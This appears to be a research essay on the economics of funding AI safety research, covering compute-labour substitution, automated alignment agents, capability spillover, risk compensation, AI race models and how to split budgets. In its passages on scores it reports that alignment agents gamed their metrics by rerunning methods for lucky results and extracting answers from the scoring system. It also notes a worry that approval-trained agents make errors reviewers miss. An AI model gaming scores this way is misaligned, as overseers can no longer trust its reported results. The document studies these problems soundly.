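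The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with each input starting at one unit. In the last column, a funder starts by spending equally on both inputs. The price of labour then falls 100-fold, and the funder redivides the same budget to get the most research effort.

| σ | 10 times the labour, same compute | 100 times the labour, same compute | Labour 100 times cheaper, same budget |
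|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 51 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If σ is 0.5 and compute is fixed, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. A funder who can also buy compute does better, because the savings on labour pay for more experiments. Once the price of labour stabilises, doubling spending on both inputs doubles research effort. Cheap labour therefore raises the curve, but the curve's shape still depends on crowding. If λ is 0.5, the 3.3-fold rise in effort yields only 1.8 times as much new knowledge per year.

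Safety researchers who study small open-weight models can rent more chips, so the last column describes them best. Those who need to run experiments on a company's newest model depend on the compute the company gives them, so the fixed-compute columns fit them better.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by comparing research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute is measured as raw computation, σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. If it is measured as the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its newest models, σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean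 that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two measures disagree because models grew so quickly. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if computation could substitute for staff. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which is consistent with being unable to replace large experiments with staff.

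Both estimates are based on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, in which experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio would affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

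Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and list no newer estimate. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below 1, in this case between research tasks, and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. In such a model, making agents cheaper at tasks they already do helps less and less, and further gains depend on reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

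### Returns to AI software research

Cunningham and colleagues take the algorithmic efficiency of AI software to have tripled each year. This efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Inputs to AI software research also roughly tripled each year, so the long-run elasticity, λ/(1−φ), is about 1. Permanently doubling research effort would therefore eventually double efficiency. The same elasticity was 0.29 for the American economy and 5 for Moore's law.

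The estimate depends on the measure of progress. Cunningham and colleagues list other studies in which the yearly gain in efficiency ranges from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in inputs, those figures imply elasticities of about 0.4 and 2.1.

An elasticity of 1 means that φ equals 1 − λ, so φ is 0.5 if λ is 0.5. Each percentage gain then becomes harder as the software improves. Economists call this effect fishing out, and it is much milder here than in the economy as a whole. According to Cunningham and colleagues, work by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI and a 2025 report from Forethought also find φ below 1 for software. Whitfill and Wu report that Erdil and colleagues found that the elasticity could be above 1, but that the evidence from different kinds of software was mixed.

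Software research also has a feedback loop, because better algorithms make the next AI systems that do research cheaper or more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score. They estimate that if each point on the index raised research productivity by 15 percent, progress would accelerate without any growth in other inputs. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 percent per point, and rising.

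Safety research mostly lacks this loop. A better test for deception doesn't make agents cheaper, but safety researchers benefit from the better agents that other research produces. Their curve can rise every few months without any spending by safety funders, which affects when those funders should spend. Nobody has measured the elasticity for safety research itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that a company using all its compute for safety could halve the hazard every 2.9 months, but this rate is also based on judgment rather than measurement.

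### How well can AI systems do research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. On each task, the model described its experiments to a separate coding agent, which ran them on one chip for up to 40 hours. The baseline for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task. On the other seven, it was about 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the baseline (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

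The result suggests that good judgment can partly replace compute, but more thinking isn't always worth the money. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, it needed about 28 percent less compute to reach the same score, although the estimate is consistent with no saving. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 a run and saved about $28 of chip time. For an experiment that used thousands of chips, the same thinking would easily save more than it cost.

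Efficiency has also improved faster than results. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months. We would expect this gap if scores flatten during a run, because large savings in compute would then bring smaller gains in the final result. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions.

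In an Anthropic experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

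In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Chen and colleagues gave agents the task of reducing ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The paper reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

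The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20 percent, but the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also tried a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. This result is much better evidence of practical value than the earlier transfer test, although Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the kind of audit that produced the score.

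### Crowding among copies

Agents that share an underlying model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Wen and colleagues found that agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. In the later experiment, 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, but assigning agents directions from human researchers did not help.

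Independent attempts also have steeply diminishing returns. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Agents can improve on this by learning from each other. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23 to 17 percent, though they ran each version only once. These experiments are too few to show whether λ is higher or lower for agents than for people.

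### Which safety problems come with a score?

In both alignment experiments, the agents learned from an automatic score within hours whether a method had worked. Some other safety problems can be scored this way too. For example, researchers can count how often a monitor catches planted sabotage, or have a computer check a mathematical proof. Another version of Chen and colleagues' report has a title that describes its scope more exactly, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

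Removing the score seems to make AI systems less efficient at research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for checking progress on four TasteVal tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score.

A score can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping for a lucky result. In the earlier experiment, agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes the Arcadia Impact alignment team's effort to learn how such misbehaviour depends on the task and the metric. Some dangerous failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked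 for days, so each attempt would cost far more than the half-hour training runs Chen and colleagues used.

### Work that is hard to check

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important safety judgments can't be scored reliably. These include whether good behaviour in tests will continue in deployment, and how much confidence many imperfect studies justify together. Experts can disagree about such questions or share the same mistake. Anthropic built a benchmark called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its preferred choices 77 percent of the time. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators confirmed that the experts agreed more often than chance only after talking over their judgments.

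If people must check the work, their time limits the returns. Suppose a study takes 100 hours of research and 20 hours of expert checking, all at $150 an hour, for a total of $18,000. If agents do the research at $4 an hour, the study costs $3,400, so the same budget buys 5.3 times as many studies. Even if the agents were free, it would buy only 6 times as many. Once the available experts are fully occupied, extra money mostly raises their pay, and the curve goes back to the shape it had when people did the research.

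Checking AI work may also take longer than checking human work. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents trained to win human approval will make the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, some of which will look unlike human errors. If checking took 60 hours instead of 20, the budget would buy less than twice as many studies as before.

A large volume of research can also contain little independent evidence, because agents share training data and methods. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), averaging 100 studies is as informative as averaging 3.3 independent ones, and increasing the number to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Other sciences correct shared errors when later results contradict them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

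Others think that automation can make checking cheaper too. *Alignment is not solved* suggests writing a rubric for work that has no natural score, letting agents optimise for it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit. On this view, people need only build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read and understand, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that agents can do a huge amount of the experimental work needed to test and improve evaluation methods.

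In the example above, cutting the experts' time from 20 hours to 2 would make the budget cover 26 times as many studies, if the AI reviewers cost little. Experts could safely cut their time that much only if they had good evidence that the AI reviewers catch serious errors. Planting known errors would provide some of that evidence, but it would not test the reviewers on mistakes that no person has thought of.

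## Can more safety research fail to lower risk?

A correct safety finding can still fail to make people safer. It may speed up the development of dangerous systems, encourage developers to take more risk, or go unused. The usual formulas linking research to risk assume that more research never raises risk, so they leave out the worst of these outcomes. Nobody has measured the net effect of AI safety research, so whether more spending lowers or raises risk is an empirical question.

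### Safety methods that make AI more capable

Capability spillover is the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more capable. For example, customers spend more on a more obedient model, and its developer uses the revenue to buy more chips and hire more staff. Dangerous systems then arrive earlier, which leaves less time for all other safety research.

The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017 to teach goals that are hard to write down. The method later proved commercially valuable. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3,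 which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

Critics argue that RLHF helped set off the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT, and that it teaches models to please their raters rather than to be safe. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, replied in 2023 that companies had other ways to make models helpful, such as training them on examples of good answers, so RLHF sped up progress only a little. He also argued that researchers needed a simple method like this before they could study harder problems. If companies would have invented RLHF within a year anyway because it was profitable, safety researchers did little to speed up progress, but they also deserve little credit for making models safer.

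Safety research can fail to lower risk if it also speeds up AI development. In one scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the cumulative hazard over an 18-month dangerous period is 1.39, and one more month of delay would lower it by about 0.083. A method that cuts the hazard by 10 percent would therefore leave the risk roughly unchanged if it also shortened the period by a little under two months. These figures rest on judgment, and under other assumptions acceleration could even reduce risk. Delay helps in Gan's scenario because it gives safety knowledge more time to grow. If the danger came only from having AI systems in use, and did not increase with their capability, a shorter period would lower risk by reducing exposure. More capable models can also do more safety research, which offsets part of the harm from acceleration.

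If every safety gain brings a proportional speed-up, spillover lowers the whole returns curve, and the curve becomes negative if the harm exceeds the gain. If the speed-up depends on the money spent instead, spillover bends the curve downwards. Suppose the first billion dollars lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and each further billion lowers it by half as much as the one before, but spillover from each billion raises the risk by 0.3 points. The first three billion dollars then lower the risk by 1.7, 0.7 and 0.2 points respectively, but the fourth billion raises it by 0.05 points.

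Safety research is more likely to fail to lower risk when it also improves the model itself. Training methods that make models follow instructions are among the kinds of work most likely to have this problem, while tests for deception and protection of models against theft are among the least likely.

### Safer systems, riskier use

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many Americans would have died on the roads without the safety rules of 1966, which required seat belts and other devices in new cars. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls finding that the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of driver deaths did not change. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead describes the result as lives saved inside cars and lost outside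 them. On either account, drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which is called risk compensation.

Peltzman now calls the original study primitive, and says that critics accept the basic theory but still debate the size of drivers' response. Most tests have found some response, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a 2006 study of airbags and antilock brakes. But *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that the engineering benefits of safety devices far outweighed the response. Airbags may be an exception, since *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) cites evidence that riskier driving offset their initial benefit.

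The evidence on seat belts shows how hard the response is to measure. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that controlled tests and crash records suggest belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of overall death rates suggest about 10 percent. They attribute the gap partly to riskier driving and partly to crash records, which leave out everyone who avoided a crash. But the gap is not a measure of risk compensation, because the studies measure different things, as Maheshri and Winston acknowledge. If belts halved each wearer's risk and few people already wore them, a law that persuaded a fifth of travellers to start would cut deaths by about 10 percent even if nobody drove less carefully.

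The evidence on newer devices is clearer. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied registered cars in Texas over nine years and found that driver-assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking, cut the risk of an accident by 11 to 14 percent and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. They designed the study to capture the effect after any change in how people drive, so the systems reduced risk even if drivers became less careful.

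An AI developer could respond to safety research by deploying a system more widely, releasing it sooner or giving it more freedom to act. Let D be the amount of deployment, h the risk per unit of deployment and R the total risk. A simple model of the developer's choice is

R = h · D

payoff = (1 + D) · (1 − R)

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, a world without the system is worth 1, and each unit of deployment adds 1. The developer picks the amount of deployment, D, with the highest payoff. When h is below 1, that amount is (1/h − 1)/2. Safety research lowers h.

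| Risk per unit of deployment | Deployment chosen | Total risk | Total risk if deployment cannot exceed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 45% | 5% |

The first halving of h makes deployment, D, six times as large, so the total risk triples. If D only doubled each time h halved, the total risk would stay the same. That happens if the developer considers a world without the system as bad as a catastrophe, which replaces the 1 in the payoff with 0. The developer then chooses a risk of 50 percent whatever the value of h.

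These risks are so high because the developer's benefits are assumed to grow without limit. In practice, customers, chips and electricity are limited. With a limit on deployment (last column), research first raises the risk and then lowers it. Risk compensation can therefore make the returns to research start below zero and rise later, and a funder who stopped after the first halving of h would have increased the risk.

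The size of the effect depends on how much developers hold back out of caution. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which competing companies trade safety against performance. If the companies are somewhat cautious, competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough. If they already operate near the highest performance they can achieve, they cannot take much more risk, so better safety methods lower it. Safety research may therefore do the most good when developers care least about safety, provided they still use the results. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough can raise the total risk in the model, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

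Risk compensation is weakest for research on systems that companies will deploy anyway, especially if the research doesn't also make them comfortable releasing a more dangerous successor. Developers should become more cautious when tests reveal an unexpected danger, though they could become less cautious if a dangerous model passes.

### Adoption in a race

Safety methods often require extra compute, delay a release or make a product less useful. A developer that adopts a method with these drawbacks alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each may wait for the others even if all would prefer that everyone adopted it.

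Besides cost, pressure on a developer can keep it from adopting the most effective safety methods. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a developer that shares a safety researcher's concerns, or negotiates with staff who do, will adopt the measures that reduce risk most for their cost, but one under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees will adopt whatever satisfies those groups. Under such pressure, a less effective method that outsiders can understand and verify may have a better chance of adoption than a more effective one that they can't.

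Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. With X for performance compute and Y for safety compute,

performance = B · X^b

safety odds = A · Y^a / performance^c

The safety odds are the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and c measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, and if one does, they all lose the prize and suffer a further loss.

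If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(a − bc). With a and b at 0.5 and c at 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper compute raises the risk of disaster if c is greater than a/b. General support for AI companies can therefore raise the risk even if they keep spending the same share on safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily without neglecting safety, but a smaller subsidy may raise the risk. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many sets of values, but did not prove them.

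We can use the same equations to work out what a safety breakthrough would achieve. Suppose there are two identical developers, a and b are 0.5, and c is 1. Suppose also that each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning, and that A is set so that the risk of disaster starts at 19 percent.

| Change in safety research | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
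| A doubles, and developers do not react | 10% |
| A doubles, and developers react | 14% |
| Developers wrongly believe that A has doubled | 25% |

When A actually doubles, the developers cut safety compute by 23 percent and increase performance compute by about half. This removes about 40 percent of the benefit. When they only believe that A has doubled, they make the same changes, but no improvement in safety methods compensates for them. Research that makes safety look easier than it is can therefore have a negative return.

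*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic but delays it. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk.

When more than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, they keep going even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that left the race would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it might as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it may also improve safety, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capability (UChicago Harris, 2026), but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A grant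 of computing power to every developer could therefore lower or raise the risk depending on the number of firms, which a safety funder can't easily change.

In both models, developers calculate their best strategy perfectly, but real people seem to react to competition in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. Because the game was simplified, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size at an AI company.

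Gan's model suggests that safety research can lower risk considerably during a race, but far less than coordination could. In the model, three competing labs that each devote 5 percent of their compute to safety face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote 25 percent lowers the risk to 54 percent. A common rule on the share of compute for capability research, which slows all three labs, lowers it to 4 percent. Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Its audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work.

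One developer might be able to slow the race by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit that a common rule would bring. Gan also warns that rivals may not slow down at all, depending on how the prize for winning works.

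Low adoption reduces the returns to safety research at every level of spending, but it can't make them negative unless the research also speeds up AI development or creates false confidence. Low adoption is least likely for methods that are cheap and easy for outsiders to verify. Redwood suggests AI control, which tries to keep systems from causing harm even if they have dangerous goals, because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than a system's goals. Methods that make a product more useful are also adopted easily, as RLHF was, but they do the most to advance AI capabilities.

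Safety research that few developers use today may still lower risk later. A law or a serious accident could make every developer adopt methods that have been available for years, much as seat belts saved many more lives once most people wore them. The curve could then rise sharply without any new research, and funders might mistake the jump for a return on their latest grants.

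## How should a budget be divided under each shape?

A funder can divide a budget sensibly without knowing how much risk a dollar removes, but the shape of the returns curves still matters. The division depends only on how the research agendas compare, so anything that lowers the returns to all of them by the same proportion, such as low adoption by developers, does not change it.

Suppose a funder has $100 million for two agendas, A and B. For the same spending, A's results are three times as valuable as B's. This could mean that A's results would lower the risk three times as much, or that A is three times as likely to turn out to matter. If A gets a million dollars, B gets b million, and f is the returns curve they share, then

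total value = 3·f(a) + f(b), with a + b = 100

### The equal-marginal rule

If the last dollar spent on B achieves more than the last dollar spent on A, the funder should move a dollar from A to B. When returns diminish, each such move narrows the gap, and once the two last dollars achieve the same, no further move helps. In the example, the best division therefore satisfies

3·f′(a) = f′(b)

where f′ is the slope of the curve. Rao (2026), in *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation*, proves the general rule while asking how a martial artist should divide practice among different kicks. If returns always diminish, there is exactly one best division. Every funded option has the same marginal return, and the first dollar for any unfunded option would achieve no more than that. Economists call a division that leaves some option with nothing a corner solution.

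*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes a practical version of this rule that planners use to search for lost objects. They set a high minimum return on effort, search only the places that meet it, and lower the minimum until the effort runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its budget on the same principle.

Gan applies the rule to where an AI company should find extra compute for safety research. The company should take it from customers or from capability research, whichever leaves customers with the smaller loss for the same reduction in hazard. In Gan's baseline, customers are the better source if they can quickly use the compute that capability research will free when it ends. But customers lose more with each further unit taken from them, so for a large enough increase in safety research, capability research becomes the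 better source.

### Three curves with diminishing returns

On a logarithmic curve, f(x) = ln x and the slope is 1/x. The rule gives 3/a = 1/b, so a = 3b and the split is 75:25. The shares stay the same for any budget.

Earlier spending counts towards these shares. If each agenda has already received $20 million, the $140 million total should end up as $105 million for A and $35 million for B, so A gets $85 million of the new money and B gets $15 million. If each has already received $50 million, all of the new money should go to A.

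On a power-law curve, f(x) = x^q and the slope is q·x^(q−1), so

a/b = 3^(1/(1−q))

With q = 0.3, the ratio is 4.8 and the split is about 83:17. With q = 0.5, the ratio is 9 and the split is 90:10. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* describes the curve that Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell, which has an exponent of 0.625 and would give a split of 95:5. As q approaches 1, the curve approaches a straight line and A's share approaches 100 percent.

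On a saturating exponential with a scale of $50 million, f(x) = 1 − e^(−x/50). The rule gives

3·e^(−a/50) = e^(−b/50), so a − b = 50·ln 3 ≈ 55

With less than about $55 million, the funder should give everything to A, because A's last dollar is still worth more than B's first. The funder should divide any money beyond that equally between A and B, so a budget of $100 million would split about 77:23 and one of $500 million about 55:45.

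Choosing the wrong split often wastes little money, even though the splits are quite different. The table shows how much of the $100 million each split wastes, meaning how much less money could achieve the same total if it were divided perfectly.

| Split (A:B) | Waste if returns are logarithmic | Waste if they follow a square root | Waste if they follow the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | $12 million | $20 million | $14 million |
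| 75:25 | None | $4 million | $0.1 million |
| 90:10 | $9 million | None | $3 million |
| 100:0 | Formula fails at zero | $10 million | $10 million |

Misjudging the agendas' relative value can cost far more. If returns are logarithmic and B is really the agenda worth three times as much, the 75:25 split wastes $42 million. A funder who is confident that returns diminish should therefore spend more effort on comparing the agendas than on the exact curve.

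The comparison has to include how quickly each agenda runs out of good projects. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) and *ZEBRA* (2026), which divides a budget among the stages of a task for AI models, both solve the general case for saturating exponentials. The first dollar spent on an option is worth the option's maximum value divided by its scale. If B's scale is $10 million instead of $50 million, B's first dollar is worth 1/10 and A's is worth 3/50, so the first $5 million should go to B, even though A could eventually achieve three times as much. The full $100 million should be split about 79:21 between A and B.

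### Thresholds and rising returns

Suppose A needs $120 million before it achieves anything and B needs $60 million, and that each then delivers its full value at once. The total value is

3·(1 if a ≥ 120, otherwise 0) + (1 if b ≥ 60, otherwise 0)

With $100 million, the funder can't reach A's threshold, so the best possible total is 1, from funding only B. The 75:25 split achieves nothing, yet it satisfies the equal-marginal rule, because one more dollar would achieve nothing for either agenda.

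A costs $40 million per unit of value and B costs $60 million, so the funder should look for a partner to contribute $20 million toward A before settling for B. If no partner appears, funding B leaves $40 million for other work. With a budget of $120 million, the funder should fund A instead of B, and with $180 million, it should fund both.

Rao shows that with many agendas, this becomes the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack when they don't all fit. No one knows a fast method that solves every large case, but a funder with 12 candidate agendas has only 4,096 combinations to check.

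S-shaped curves create a milder version of the problem. Suppose each agenda achieves a share x²/(x² + 50²) of its full value, so that $50 million achieves half. With $100 million, the best division gives everything to A, for a total of 2.4. A funder who had given everything to B would have a total of only 0.8. Moving a large sum to A would raise that total, but moving a single dollar would not, because A's first dollar achieves almost nothing.

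Funding only A remains best until the budget reaches about $120 million, well past the steepest part of A's curve. At that point, the funder should cut A's grant from $120 million to $87 million and give B about $33 million all at once. A gradual start would leave B on the flat part of its curve.

Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, find that such reversals can happen more than once as the budget grows. In one example, the second project needs twice as much money as the first to achieve 1.8 times as much. The first project initially gets the whole budget, then loses all its funding to the second, and later gets some of it back. A research group could therefore lose its grant because its funder became richer, even if the funder's opinion of its work had not changed.

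### When the thresholds are unknown

Uncertainty about the thresholds can make splitting the budget the better choice again. Suppose each agenda's threshold is equally likely to fall in any doubling between $1 million and $1 billion. Expected returns are then logarithmic over that range, as in Cotton-Barratt's derivation. With $75 million, A has a 62 percent chance of success, and with $25 million, B has a 47 percent chance, for a combined expected value of 2.3. Giving A the full $100 million raises its chance to only 67 percent, for an expected value of 2.0.

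Uncertainty over a narrow range doesn't have this effect. Suppose A needs between $80 million and $160 million and B between $40 million and $80 million, with the probability again spread evenly on a log scale. The budget can't cover both minimums. Giving B $80 million guarantees a value of 1, slightly more than the expected 0.97 from giving everything to A. *Concave and convex altruism* notes that uncertainty smooths a threshold but may leave an S-shaped curve, for which concentration can still be best.

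### Alternative routes and necessary parts

So far, we have assumed that the value of each agenda does not depend on the other. But A and B might be two ways to solve the same problem, such as detecting deception in AI systems. Success with one would then make success with the other less useful.

Suppose A's chance of success is 0.6·(1 − e^(−a/50)) and B's is 0.2·(1 − e^(−b/50)). If they serve separate goals of equal value, the best split is 77:23, as before. If they are independent routes to the same goal, the funder wants to maximise

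chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − P_A)·(1 − P_B)

where P_A and P_B are the two chances of success. Money for B now helps only if A fails, which it does about half the time, and B's share falls to about 5 percent.

If both agendas must succeed, the funder maximises P_A·P_B instead. The factors 0.6 and 0.2 scale the result of every split equally, so they no longer affect the best split, which is 50:50. If A has already received $50 million and B nothing, B should get $75 million of the new money. In the pure weakest-link case, all the money goes to the less advanced agenda until it catches up.

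Funding several alternative routes at once is worthwhile only because nobody knows which will work. Rao proves that when results are certain and only the best one counts, the funder should put everything into one option, even if returns diminish. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that when results are uncertain, parallel research is generally worthwhile, unless increasing returns outweigh the benefit of having several chances. They also show that competing teams tend to choose projects that are too similar, because each wants the credit for success while society needs only one team to succeed.

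Paying for several routes can even save money. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example by the economist Richard Nelson about developing a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which costs another $50 million to finish. A worse design costs $100 million to finish. With one prototype, the project costs $90 million on average and takes 58 months. With two built at the same time, it costs $88 million and takes 51 months. Building more than two would save more time but cost more.

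Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, considers developing several designs in parallel most clearly justified when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Some AI safety work fits this description. For example, a funder could pay for small trials of several training methods before choosing one for a costly test on a frontier model, provided that results on small models are a good guide to results on large ones.

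The value of a second route also depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended funding teams that work under different assumptions, since this makes it more likely that at least some are right. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that techniques already close to current practice, including RLHF, share almost all their weaknesses. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and any one is enough for safety, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

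A less reliable technique can therefore deserve more money than a more reliable one. Suppose the existing technique fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only in cases where the existing technique also fails, lowers the combined failure rate to 5 percent. Adding instead one that fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the existing technique, lowers the combined rate to 2 percent. Dung and Mai suggest research on combining AI debate, in which systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, with methods that alter a model's internal representations, because the two approaches have mostly different weaknesses. They call their theoretical comparison exploratory, so it is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for setting exact budget shares.

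### Small donors and large funders

A donor with $50,000 can treat returns as linear and should give everything to the agenda where the next dollar achieves most. Suppose returns are logarithmic, larger funders have given $50 million each to agendas A and B, and the next dollar achieves three times as much in A as in B. The donor should then give the whole $50,000 to A. If the larger funders had instead given $75 million to A and $25 million to B, the next dollar would achieve the same in either.

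Larger funders may also react to the gift. If one gives A $50,000 less as a result, the small donor has in effect paid for whatever that funder buys instead. Small donors can avoid this by supporting work that large funders cannot or will not pay for. *We need unhobbled donors* recommends this role, and Coefficient Giving's estimate that outside donors' grants have higher returns is consistent with that advice.

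The work of investigating grants is also a kind of threshold. In *Concave and convex altruism*, Carl Shulman mentions donor lotteries as one response. If 100 donors each put $5,000 into a pot and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole $500,000, each still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research. Donors can also pledge money to a project on condition that others bring it up to its threshold, so nobody pays for half of a project that is useless until complete.

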